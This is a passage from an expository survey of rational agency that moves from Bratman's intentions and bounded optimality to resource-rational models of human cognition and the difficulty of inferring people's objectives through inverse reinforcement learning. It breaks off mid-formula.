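Dennett and Newell explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this leaves out intentions, which are more than strong desires. Someone can want to spend Saturday in the mountains and also want to spend it at home, but once they intend to go to the mountains, they have settled what they will do.

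Bratman thought that people need intentions because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. Someone who intends to go to the mountains next has to work out how to get there. The intention also rules out incompatible options, such as inviting friends to lunch at home, which leaves less to think about. And people tend not to reconsider their intentions, so others can rely on them.

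AI researchers turned this into the belief–desire–intention model, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, among others, developed into working systems. In outline, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It updates its beliefs from its latest percepts.
2. It looks for options that would satisfy its desires and that fit its existing intentions.
3. It commits itself to some of them, which become intentions.
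4. It finds a plan for each intention and carries out the next step.
5. It drops an intention once it has achieved it, finds it impossible or no longer has a reason for it.

The main design question is how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Suppose a commuter has planned a journey, and rethinking it takes two minutes and has a one in fifty chance of finding a route that is twenty minutes faster. Rethinking saves 0.4 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes, so the commuter should keep to the plan. If the radio reports a signal failure and the chance rises to one in two, rethinking saves ten minutes on average and is worth the time.

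In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff compared simulated agents that finished each plan before reconsidering with others that reconsidered after every step. The agents that finished their plans did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered after every step did better when it changed quickly. Commitment is therefore a way of dealing with limited time, and how much is sensible depends on how quickly the world changes.

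Bratman's account also gives Gustafsson's professor a reason to make a plan and stick to it, instead of paying the dean to keep a contract the professor already had.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compared four answers to the question of what AI should try to build. The most demanding is perfect rationality, which no agent can achieve outside trivial environments because calculating takes time.

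An agent is calculatively rational if it arrives at the action that was best when it started to think, however long that takes. Russell and Subramanian thought that most AI research had aimed at this in practice. A chess program can have this property and still be useless, because it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a form of what is called metalevel rationality, in which an agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort it spends deliberating. Russell and Subramanian interpret this to mean that the agent finds the best combination of a line of thought and the action it leads to. But choosing a line of thought also takes thought, and may be harder than the original problem.

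Their own proposal, bounded optimality, applies the standard to programs instead of actions or lines of thought. Let M be a machine and let L be the set of programs it can run. Each program l produces some agent function when it runs on M, and V(l, M, E) is the average utility of that function over a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

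This means that no other program the machine can run would do better on average in those environments. The corresponding formula for perfect rationality selects the best of *all* agent functions, including those that no program on the machine could produce in time. For example, a program that always finds the best chess move but takes a week to do it has a different agent function from the ideal one, because it is still computing when its time runs out and it loses the game.

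Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Most of them don't play chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet say which one. Because the definition doesn't help anyone find the best program, they turned to a much simpler machine.

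### Sorting the mail

Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to the right bin. It can use various neural networks to read the code, and the slower ones are more accurate. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and when the next one arrives, the machine must either sort the current letter using the best reading it has or reject it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine has two networks. The quick one takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, and the slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 97 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive after 2 seconds or after 6. If a correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and anything else 0, then:

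| Program | Next letter after 2 seconds | Next letter after 6 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slow network only | 0 | 0.97 | 0.485 |
| Quick network, then slow | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.785 |

Running both networks is best because the machine always has some answer ready and improves on it if there is time. This helps only when the machine doesn't know how long it has. If the next letter always came after 6 seconds, the slow network alone would do just as well. Russell and Subramanian prove that one well-chosen network is always enough when the deadline is known, or when each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount.

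For unpredictable deadlines, they give methods for finding the best sequence and test them in a simulation with forty networks. The best sequence and the best single network both got the most done at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7 per cent better, a modest gain that needs no extra computing power. The sequence also performed well as the intervals between letters became more irregular, and its lead over the single network grew.

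A sequence tailored to one pattern of arrivals may not suit another. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine. They built a single sorting program that, on a machine four times as fast, beat the tailored sequences at every arrival rate they tried.

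The sorting machine's designers decided how long it should deliberate when they chose the order of its networks, so the machine doesn't have to work this out while running. Bounded optimality thus avoids the endless deliberation about deliberation that makes metalevel rationality so hard to achieve. It also goes further than Simon's satisficing, because the designers can choose the whole procedure, not only when to stop searching.

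### One chess move by every definition

Suppose a club chess player has three minutes to choose a move and will lose if they take longer. The position contains a forced win that begins with a rook sacrifice. Someone who looked at the sacrifice first would see the win within a minute, but this player's usual way of searching would take twenty minutes to reach it. The player is in the middle of an attack on the other side of the board, and after two and a half minutes they play a sound attacking move that keeps a small advantage.

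| Definition | What is held fixed | What must be best | Where the objective lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The goals and information that an observer attributes to the player | The move the observer predicts | In the observer's description | An observer who sees the win predicts the wrong move, then concludes that the player missed it |
| Knowledge level | The player's goals and knowledge, with everything that follows from them | Nothing, but the move must lead to a goal | In the player, as Newell describes them | Wrong prediction, because anyone who knows the rules and the position "knows" the win |
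| Agent in the 1995 textbook | The player's senses and possible actions | Nothing | Outside, in the scoring of the game | An agent, however bad the move |
| Weak notion of agency | The four properties | Nothing | In the player's goal-directed behaviour | An agent, if we extend the notion from computers to people |
| Autonomous agent with its own agenda | The player's place in the game | Nothing | In the player's agenda | An agent, since the move affects the positions they will see later |
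| Belief–desire–intention | The plan to attack, until there is reason to drop it | Nothing, but the move must serve the plan | In the player's desires and intentions | Reasonable, if nothing suggested that the plan needed rethinking |
| Perfect rationality | What the player has perceived and knew beforehand | The move | Outside, in a utility function | Not rational, because the sacrifice was better |
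| Calculative rationality | The position when the player starts to think | The move they eventually reach | Outside, in a utility function | Not rational, though they would have been if they had thought for twenty minutes and lost on time |
| Metalevel rationality | The three-minute limit | The line of thought together with the move | Outside, in a utility function | Not rational, because they should have looked at the sacrifice first |
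| Bounded optimality | The player's brain and the games they are likely to face | The whole method of choosing moves | Outside, in a utility function | One move cannot settle it |

The metalevel verdict seems unfair, because the player could not have known that the sacrifice was worth examining without examining it, but they could have followed a rule of checking every sacrifice first. Suppose the rule finds a win in 2 per cent of positions and gains half a point each time, but in the other 98 per cent the lost time lowers the player's score by 0.02 points on average. The rule then gains 0.01 points per position and loses about 0.02, so the player does better without it, and the best method they could follow would miss this win. If they preferred wilder openings and the rule found a win in 10 per cent of positions, it would gain 0.05 points and lose 0.018, and they should adopt it.

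Bounded optimality is therefore the most sensible standard for judging the player, but also the hardest to apply. We can say exactly what a computer is and which programs it can run, but the line between machine and program is unclear in a person because practice changes the brain. If a month of training only gives the player a new program, they fall short of the standard whenever training would help. But if it gives them a new machine, nearly any settled habit might be the best the old machine could do.

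## Human thought as the best use of limited means, since 1990

Psychologists who apply bounded optimality to people must decide what counts as the machine before they can test whether it runs the best program. They measure or assume a person's limits, work out the best that anyone with those limits could do, and compare this with what people do. The approach grew out of a theory that at first assumed almost no limits.

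### Predicting the mind from its surroundings

Cognitive psychologists usually guess at the mind's machinery and predict behaviour from that. In 1990 John Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, proposed to predict behaviour from the environment instead, on the assumption that the mind is well adapted to it. He called this method rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list its six steps:

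1. Say exactly what the mind is trying to achieve.
2. Model the environment it is adapted to.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computing limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour under those assumptions.
5. Compare this with the experimental evidence.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Memory was one of Anderson's first applications. Suppose the purpose of memory is to supply what a person is about to need, and that searching it takes effort. The best search starts with the memories most likely to be useful and stops when the next one is no longer worth checking. If finding a useful memory has a value of 10 and the effort of checking one is 0.5 on the same scale, the search should stop once the chance that the next memory is useful falls below 5 per cent. A person whose memory works well may therefore fail to recall an old colleague's name, because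 they rarely need it.

The chance of needing a memory depends on how often and how recently it has come up. In 1991, Anderson and Lael Schooler measured this in sources such as *New York Times* headlines, where a word is more likely to appear today if it appeared yesterday than if it last appeared a month ago. People's recall depends on frequency and recency in much the same way.

The third step is the weak point because the best behaviour is often too hard for any brain to compute. A theory that assumes few limits on computation also can't explain mistakes caused by such limits.

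### Combining sight and touch

The limits of the senses are the easiest to measure. Ernst and Banks (2002) studied how people judge the height of an object that they can both see and feel. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error, and the variance σ² measures how widely the estimates scatter. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most accurate method is to weight each estimate by one over its variance:

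w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance of the combined estimate is then

σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose that sight gives a height of 10 with variance 1, and touch gives 15 with variance 4. Sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the best estimate is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11

with a variance of 4/5, or 0.8. This is better than sight alone, even though touch is much the poorer sense. A plain average would give 12.5 with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring touch altogether. A second sense helps only if the person gives it roughly the right weight.

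Ernst and Banks had four people judge the height of a simulated bar, about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots, and felt it between finger and thumb through devices that pushed back at the bar's surface. When first tested on touch alone, people could reliably tell two bars apart if the heights differed by about 8.5 per cent. By sight alone they needed a difference of only 4 per cent when the picture was clear, but 20 per cent when the dots were most scattered in depth. Given these figures, the best estimate of height is a weighted average of the two senses in which sight has a weight of about 0.82 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest one.

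The researchers then presented bars whose visible height differed from their felt height by up to 6 millimetres. None of the four people noticed the conflict. Their judgements stayed close to the visible height when the picture was clear and moved towards the felt height as the picture became noisier, by about as much as the formula predicts. They could also detect smaller differences in height with both senses than with either alone, and this improvement was also about as large as predicted.

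The noise changed randomly between trials, so people must have set the weights within the one second that each bar was present. Ernst and Banks suggest that the brain could do this without calculating the weights, by multiplying the responses of two groups of neurons, each tuned to a range of heights. A clear picture produces a sharp peak of activity, which dominates the product, while a noisy picture produces a flatter one.

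Four people is a small sample, but the test was demanding. The measurements from each sense alone fully determined the predictions, so the researchers had nothing left to adjust when they compared the predictions with the results.

### Combining sight with experience

People can use past experience as they would a second sense. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert asked ten people to point at a target 2,000 times each without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but the researchers shifted it to the right by a different amount each time, with an average of 1 centimetre and a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. Halfway to the target, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second, sometimes clear and sometimes blurred, and on some trials it did not appear at all.

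If the cursor seems to be 2 centimetres off, the true shift is probably smaller, because a shift of 1.8 is more common than one of 2.2. The formula for sight and touch applies here too, with the average shift as one estimate and the glimpse of the cursor as the other:

| View of the cursor | Uncertainty of sight (standard deviation, cm) | Best estimate if the cursor seems 2 cm off |
|---|---|---|
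| Clear | 0.36 | 1.66 |
| Blurred | 0.67 | 1.36 |
| Very blurred | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| None | No information | 1.00 |

People's pointing followed this pattern. The worse their view, the more they relied on the average, and with no view they aimed 0.97 centimetres to the left. Someone who always corrected for exactly what they saw would be right on average but make larger individual errors. With the strongest blur, their average squared error would be 0.64 instead of 0.18.

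Participants made different corrections on blurred trials than on clear ones. A rule of thumb learned by trial and error, without keeping track of how blurred the view was, would not explain this difference. Participants saw where the cursor ended up only after clear trials, so such a rule would have produced the same correction on blurred ones. Other researchers replicated the main result in 2018.

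This evidence is weaker than Ernst and Banks's in one respect, because the uncertainties in the table come from fitting the theory to the pointing data rather than from a separate test of eyesight. Körding and Wolpert acknowledged this and claimed only a qualitative match.

### Putting a price on thinking

When people choose a pension or estimate a sum, the main limits are time and attention, and these are harder to measure than eyesight. Lieder and Griffiths include them by giving thought a cost. The best mental procedure for a decision is

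h* = argmax [expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking], over all h in H

where H is the set of procedures that a human brain can carry out. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis. It applies Russell and Subramanian's standard of the best program for a given machine to one human decision at a time.

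People don't have to solve this equation to decide what to have for lunch. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already given people good procedures for most decisions. They don't expect these procedures to be perfect, because evolution and learning also have limits.

An example is a habit that looks foolish. Suppose one of two buttons pays out in each round, the left one 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent. Always pressing left would win 70 per cent of rounds. People often press left only about 70 per cent of the time, which wins

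0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

This is what would happen if they imagined a single round and pressed whichever button paid in it. Imagining three rounds and going with the majority would raise their share of wins to about 61 per cent. But if pressing a button takes three seconds and imagining a round takes one, the quick method wins about 0.145 times a second and the slower one 0.102, so the extra thought isn't worth the time. Lieder and Griffiths cite a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues that a single imagined round is best whenever acting takes up to three times as long as imagining. They also cite experiments in which people came closer to always choosing the better option as the payments rose.

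Someone who had noticed that left usually pays could press it every time without imagining anything. The explanation works only if that simpler procedure is unavailable or also takes time or effort, and the researcher chooses which procedures to include in H.

### Anchoring as a reasonable place to stop

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result, and then asked for an estimate. The estimates were closer to the number on the wheel than they should have been. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring and suggested that people start from the first number, adjust it and stop too soon.

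Stopping early can be sensible if each adjustment takes time. Suppose a first guess is typically off by 16 and each adjustment halves the remaining error. If an adjustment costs 1.5 and each unit of error costs 1, three adjustments are best. They cost 4.5 and leave an error of 2, for a total loss of 6.5, while two or four adjustments would both lose 7. Changing the costs changes the stopping point:

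| Cost of each adjustment | Cost of each unit of error | Best number of adjustments | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The remaining error is always in the direction of the first guess, so the best procedure produces an anchoring bias. The bias should grow when time is more valuable and shrink when mistakes are more serious.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with people who predicted when a commuter's bus would leave. In some rounds the participants lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others they lost both or neither. The first experiment had 24 usable participants. The researchers inferred each person's starting guess from their answers and estimated how far they moved from it towards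 the bus's actual departure time:

| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both costs had the predicted effect. The percentages are harder to interpret, because nobody could know exactly when the bus would leave. Even an ideal forecaster would overestimate the short delays and underestimate the long ones, which would look like anchoring in this analysis. So would careless clicking under time pressure. A second experiment gave people a number to start from. Their average prediction was 10.0 minutes after a low number and 12.1 after a high one, so at least some of the bias was real anchoring.

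More recent experiments produced contrary results. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) report four studies with 898 people in total, all with methods and predictions registered in advance. If anchoring comes from stopping too soon, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. This did not happen in any of the four studies.

Some of these studies are more informative than others. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and half of them had two minutes for 30 rivers. Most of that half answered only 12 to 17, or roughly one every 7 to 10 seconds. The others took about 9 seconds per river without a limit, so the deadline may have changed very little. In two other studies, anchoring was unreliable or absent. The fourth is the most convincing. Its 368 participants answered standard anchoring questions, and those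 with a time limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for those without one. Anchoring was strong in both groups, and the time limit made no detectable difference.

Röseler and colleagues did not pay people for accuracy, and they note that the bus task was quite unlike the usual anchoring tasks. People may trade time against accuracy when points depend on it, while ordinary anchoring has some other cause. The resource-rational account would then explain the bus predictions well, but its explanation of the wheel-of-fortune experiment would be doubtful.

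### Watching people plan

Researchers can rarely see which mental steps a person takes. In 2022, Griffiths, Lieder and five colleagues used mouse clicks to represent these steps. Participants guided a cartoon spider through a web in which each spot hid a gain or a loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a spot revealed its value but imposed a three-second wait. The wait represented the time that thinking takes, and the researchers could calculate the best possible strategy.

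The 95 participants in the first experiment earned about 0.9 points less per round than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking. They mostly explored whichever route looked most promising so far, as the best strategy does.

A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses appeared. The best plan was to compare the first steps of several routes when they came at the start, and to follow one route to its end before trying another when they came at the end. People adapted their strategy to each version, and no fixed strategy could account for their clicks in all of them.

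People also consistently departed from the best strategy. In a third experiment, where they could click anywhere, they tended to explore outwards from the spider's position even when other orders were just as informative. In one version they did this on 92 per cent of clicks, against 76 per cent for the best strategy. The researchers suggested that imagining a plan out of order takes extra mental effort. Adding a preference for forward exploration to their models improved the predictions.

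The suggestion is plausible, because in ordinary life people often have to imagine the first step before they can know what the second could be. But it was proposed only after the results were known. The task also made planning easier than it is for something like a career, because the screen kept showing every value participants had uncovered and nothing in the web was left to chance.

### Can any behaviour count against it?

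In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed extensive evidence that even simple perception often falls short of the best possible. They described eight kinds of failure, including setting the wrong threshold for saying that one has seen something and misjudging how confident to be. People also sometimes give the wrong weights to different sources of information, although Ernst and Banks's participants weighted them well. Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models of how people perceive and test them across many tasks.

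Other critics think that the claim of optimality is too easy to defend. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that researchers can adjust their assumptions about goals and environments until the theory fits, and compared the results to just-so stories. Taking the effort of thinking into account makes the theory even easier to fit. Suppose someone always gets a certain sum wrong. We can assume that their method takes no effort and that every other method takes more effort than a right answer is worth. Their mistake is then the best use of their limited means. We can make similar assumptions for any behaviour, so the claim that people are resource-rational doesn't rule anything out by itself.

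Lieder and Griffiths largely accept this. They describe resource rationality as a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into exact models, not as a finished theory of thought. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. When a model doesn't match behaviour, the researcher looks for a limit that the model left out. If the model already includes every reasonable limit, the search can end with the mismatch unexplained.

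This is a fair defence of the method, but a model that fits after several rounds of revision is weaker evidence than one that fits the first time. The defence is stronger when researchers specify the limits before looking at the behaviour, as Ernst and Banks did, or when they apply a model to a new situation. In the planning experiments, the optimal model had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, while the rival models built from rules of thumb had between three and nine. The optimal model still predicted people's clicks better in seven of the eight environments.

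The method has also uncovered a decision rule that nobody had described before. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer program that searches for the best procedure for a given kind of decision. For low-stakes bets in which one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the program arrived at the rule of looking only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and taking the first one that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this rule for the kind of bet it suits. The explanation came before the observation, so it is hard to call it a just-so story.

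Such predictions can also fail. When people are rewarded for how many correct perceptual judgements they make per second, researchers can use a model to calculate how long they should look before answering. Participants in these experiments waited longer than that, although critics of human reasoning often complain that people decide too quickly. The participants may hate being wrong more than they like earning points. This explanation changes the utility in the formula instead of the cost, and researchers need independent evidence of what people want before adopting it.

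## What a person's objectives are, and inferring them from behaviour

Independent evidence of what people want is hard to get. Engineers can look up a cleaning robot's objective in its design, but nobody has written down a person's objectives, and the person may not be able to state them. People still routinely judge each other's goals, mostly by watching what others do.

### Infants and the jumping circle

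People start inferring objectives from behaviour in infancy. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers took the rectangle away. The infants then looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across.

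Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants had already seen the jump many times, so novelty alone should have made them look longer at the straight path. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest route available.

*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same result with 9-month-olds, and a similar one with shapes that gave no sign of being alive. Liu and Spelke (2016) found, in three experiments with a total of 60 infants, that even six-month-olds expect others to take the path that takes the least effort. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at a character who took an unnecessary detour than at one who went straight to an object. But in a related experiment, infants of the same age gave no sign of understanding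 help as making someone else better off.

Csibra and Gergely explain these results by a principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most sensible way to reach the goal in the circumstances. Infants could apply this principle without supposing that the circle has a mind. Asked why the chicken crossed the road, we can answer "to get to the other side" or "it wanted to be on the other side", and only the second answer mentions a mental state. Explanations that leave out mental states fail when someone is mistaken. If a man walks around a wall that workers removed yesterday, and we know where he is going, we can infer from his detour that he believes the wall is still there. Csibra and Gergely think children add beliefs and desires to the principle later, but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out that infants already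 attribute them.

### Working backwards from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested how adults infer goals from behaviour. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and told them it was an alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the middle of the maze was solid in some animations and had a gap in others.

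When the alien went around a wall with a gap in it, people thought it was probably not going to B, because the gap would have been a short cut there. When the wall was solid, people could infer little from the same path about whether the alien was going to A or B.

Baker and colleagues model this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable to the extent that it would have made the observed actions likely. The model therefore needs to know how likely each action is for an alien with a given goal. It assumes that the alien usually takes the best option but sometimes doesn't:

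P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is the expected utility of option c, and β measures how reliably the alien chooses well. The alien chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the best option when β is very large. Researchers call such an agent noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after a formula in physics.

Suppose, with invented distances, that the routes have these lengths in steps:

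| Goal | Around the wall | Through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 9 |

If each step costs 1 and β is 1, an alien heading for A goes around the wall 73 per cent of the time, and one heading for B does so 5 per cent of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, an alien that goes around is heading for A with probability

0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

With β at 0.2, the two percentages are 55 and 35, and the probability of A is only 0.61. We can learn less about someone's goals from their behaviour when they pursue those goals less reliably.

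Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with people's ratings. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each version and people's ratings:

| Assumption about the goal | Judged along the way | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 |
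| It never changes, but the alien may stop somewhere first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The bottom row shows a rule of thumb that ignores the earlier part of the path, and it does nearly as well as the best version. It fails mainly when the latest steps could lead to either A or B. In some of these cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had earlier ignored the gap, but the rule of thumb gave A and B about equal ratings.

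So people seem to use the whole path, but the experiment made this easy. The researchers had told them that the alien had a goal, and had marked the possible goals on the screen. To fit the later judgements, the best version also had to include a 0.65 probability that the alien would change its goal after each step, which is high for a traveller with a purpose.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

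In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns which behaviour brings the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, a program observes behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. Russell and Andrew Ng published methods for doing this in 2000. A program that has correctly inferred what a driver is trying to achieve can handle roads the driver has never seen, and may even drive better than the driver, neither of which it could do reliably by just copying the driver's movements.

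But many different rewards explain the same behaviour. The simplest, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, is a reward of zero for everything. No action then earns the driver more than any other, so whatever the driver does is optimal. Ng and Russell's solution was to look for the rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out zero rewards because they leave no margin.

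Most researchers now use the noisily rational model instead. It also makes zero rewards an unlikely explanation for consistent choices, because a person with nothing to gain would be equally likely to choose any option. If left and right were equally likely, the probability of a driver turning left at the same junction twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers also assume that people are noisily rational when they train language models on people's choices between answers.

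The model assumes that mistakes are random, though, and people's mistakes often aren't.

### The player who lost

Russell's example is a chess player who makes a move that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that they preferred to lose.

Allowing for noise helps a machine interpret a single blunder but not a repeated one. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a player wants to win. In its model, a player who wants to win falls into a certain trap 10 per cent of the time, and one who wants to lose does so 90 per cent of the time. Each fall into the trap then divides the odds by nine, so they drop to 111 to 1 after the first and 1.4 to 1 after the third. After the fourth, the odds are more than six to one that the player wants to lose. A human opponent would instead conclude that the player doesn't know the trap.

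To reach that conclusion, the machine has to infer both what the player wants and how they choose moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's behaviour, p(R).

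The losing move on its own fits a player who wants to win and makes a mistake, and equally well a player who plans well and wants to lose. The rest of the game seems to favour the first explanation, because a skilled player who wanted to lose would hardly have defended so carefully for thirty moves. But we can always adjust the reward or the planner until the whole game fits:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
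|---|---|
| To win | Plans with ordinary human errors |
| To make exactly the moves they make, including the losing one | Always picks the most rewarding move |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To avoid exactly the moves they make | Always picks the least rewarding move |
| To lose | Plans with ordinary human errors, but for the opposite of what they want |

These five players make the same move in every possible position, so watching more games can't tell them apart. The player in the last row makes the same moves as the others because its two reversals cancel out. In the noisily rational model, changing the sign of both β and U leaves the formula unchanged, and the model excludes this player only because its users assume that β is positive.

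The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics it doesn't matter which of two theories we use if they make identical predictions. The choice does matter for a machine meant to help the player, because the machine would teach the player in the first row to avoid the trap and help the one in the last row fall into it. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an existing theorem to show that if a machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some reward function by which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

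### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out, and argue as follows:

1. From any planner and reward that fit, we can compute the player's behaviour with one extra instruction. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
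2. The player who wants nothing is just a description of the behaviour with a line or two added, so this explanation is close to the shortest possible.
3. The player who wants to lose is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally long.

They also argue that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the shortest ones, because it has to include how much of each choice is a mistake. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so a sensible explanation of a shopper's choices has to include the size of each effect. The claim about length is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

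The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would already have to know that explanation. Small differences in length also matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make the player who wants to lose about a thousand times less likely than the player who wants to win. But if the conjecture is right, the same rule makes a player with no objectives more likely than either.

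### What people assume about each other

People often agree about what someone wants and about when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. For example, to infer that a player who groans after a move regrets it, we have to assume that people groan when they are disappointed. The groan alone is not enough, because a player who wanted to lose and did everything backwards would groan too.

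The infants' expectation that actions serve goals may be an assumption of this kind, since it rules out the player who does everything backwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more detailed version, that people make the best use of limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. It also seems to rule out the backwards player only because it assumes that people think in order to get what they want, since the backwards player could have the same limits on time and memory.

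People don't always share these assumptions. Allais and Savage agreed about which lotteries people choose, but Allais thought that people choose them because they value certainty (an explanation based on the reward), while Savage decided that his own choice had been an error (an explanation based on the planner). Observing more choices between lotteries would not have settled their disagreement.

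### Objectives that conflict, overlap and change

So far we have assumed that each person has one objective to find. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he takes the drug anyway. Another addict, who is happy with his addiction, might take the same drug at the same times.

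We help the unwilling addict by supplying the drug if we count his craving as part of his reward, but by keeping the drug away if we count the craving as a fault in his planner. He might throw out his supply on Monday and buy more on Tuesday, and we would have to decide which choice reflects what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. This seems right for someone who takes the drug on impulse, but an addict can also spend all afternoon planning how to get it.

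People also pursue smaller goals as part of larger ones. When Russell was writing an essay, he was also writing its introduction, choosing words, pressing keys and moving the muscles of his hands. He points out that people commit to the larger goals and then choose among smaller tasks, because they could never compare every possible sequence of words. People pursue several such hierarchies of goals at once, and these partly overlap. Someone who walks to a shop for milk to make pancakes for a visiting friend is pursuing at least four goals. A helper could serve one of them by offering a lift to the shop, or make the trip unnecessary by telling the person that the friend has cancelled. An observer needs to know a good deal about how people organise their lives to tell which help is welcome.

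Objectives also change. Russell finds it hard to explain how a change of preferences could be rational, because it makes a person's future self less likely to do what they want now. But people must acquire preferences somehow, since newborns don't have an adult's tastes. He suggests they do so partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting the preferences that would explain the behaviour of those around them. A machine that helps someone for many years has to decide whether to serve the person's present preferences, the ones they will have in ten years or some average. It might also change the person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, which Russell compares to propaganda.

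### Whether preferences are enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the search for preferences leaves out much of what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another, and without knowing the reason for the ranking, it is hard to predict what the person would think of a new option. Someone who turns down a well-paid job might object to the commute or to the company's product. If the company then offers to let them work from home, they are likely to change their mind only if they objected to the commute.

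Their more technical complaint is about rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the value of a life is the sum of separate rewards:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

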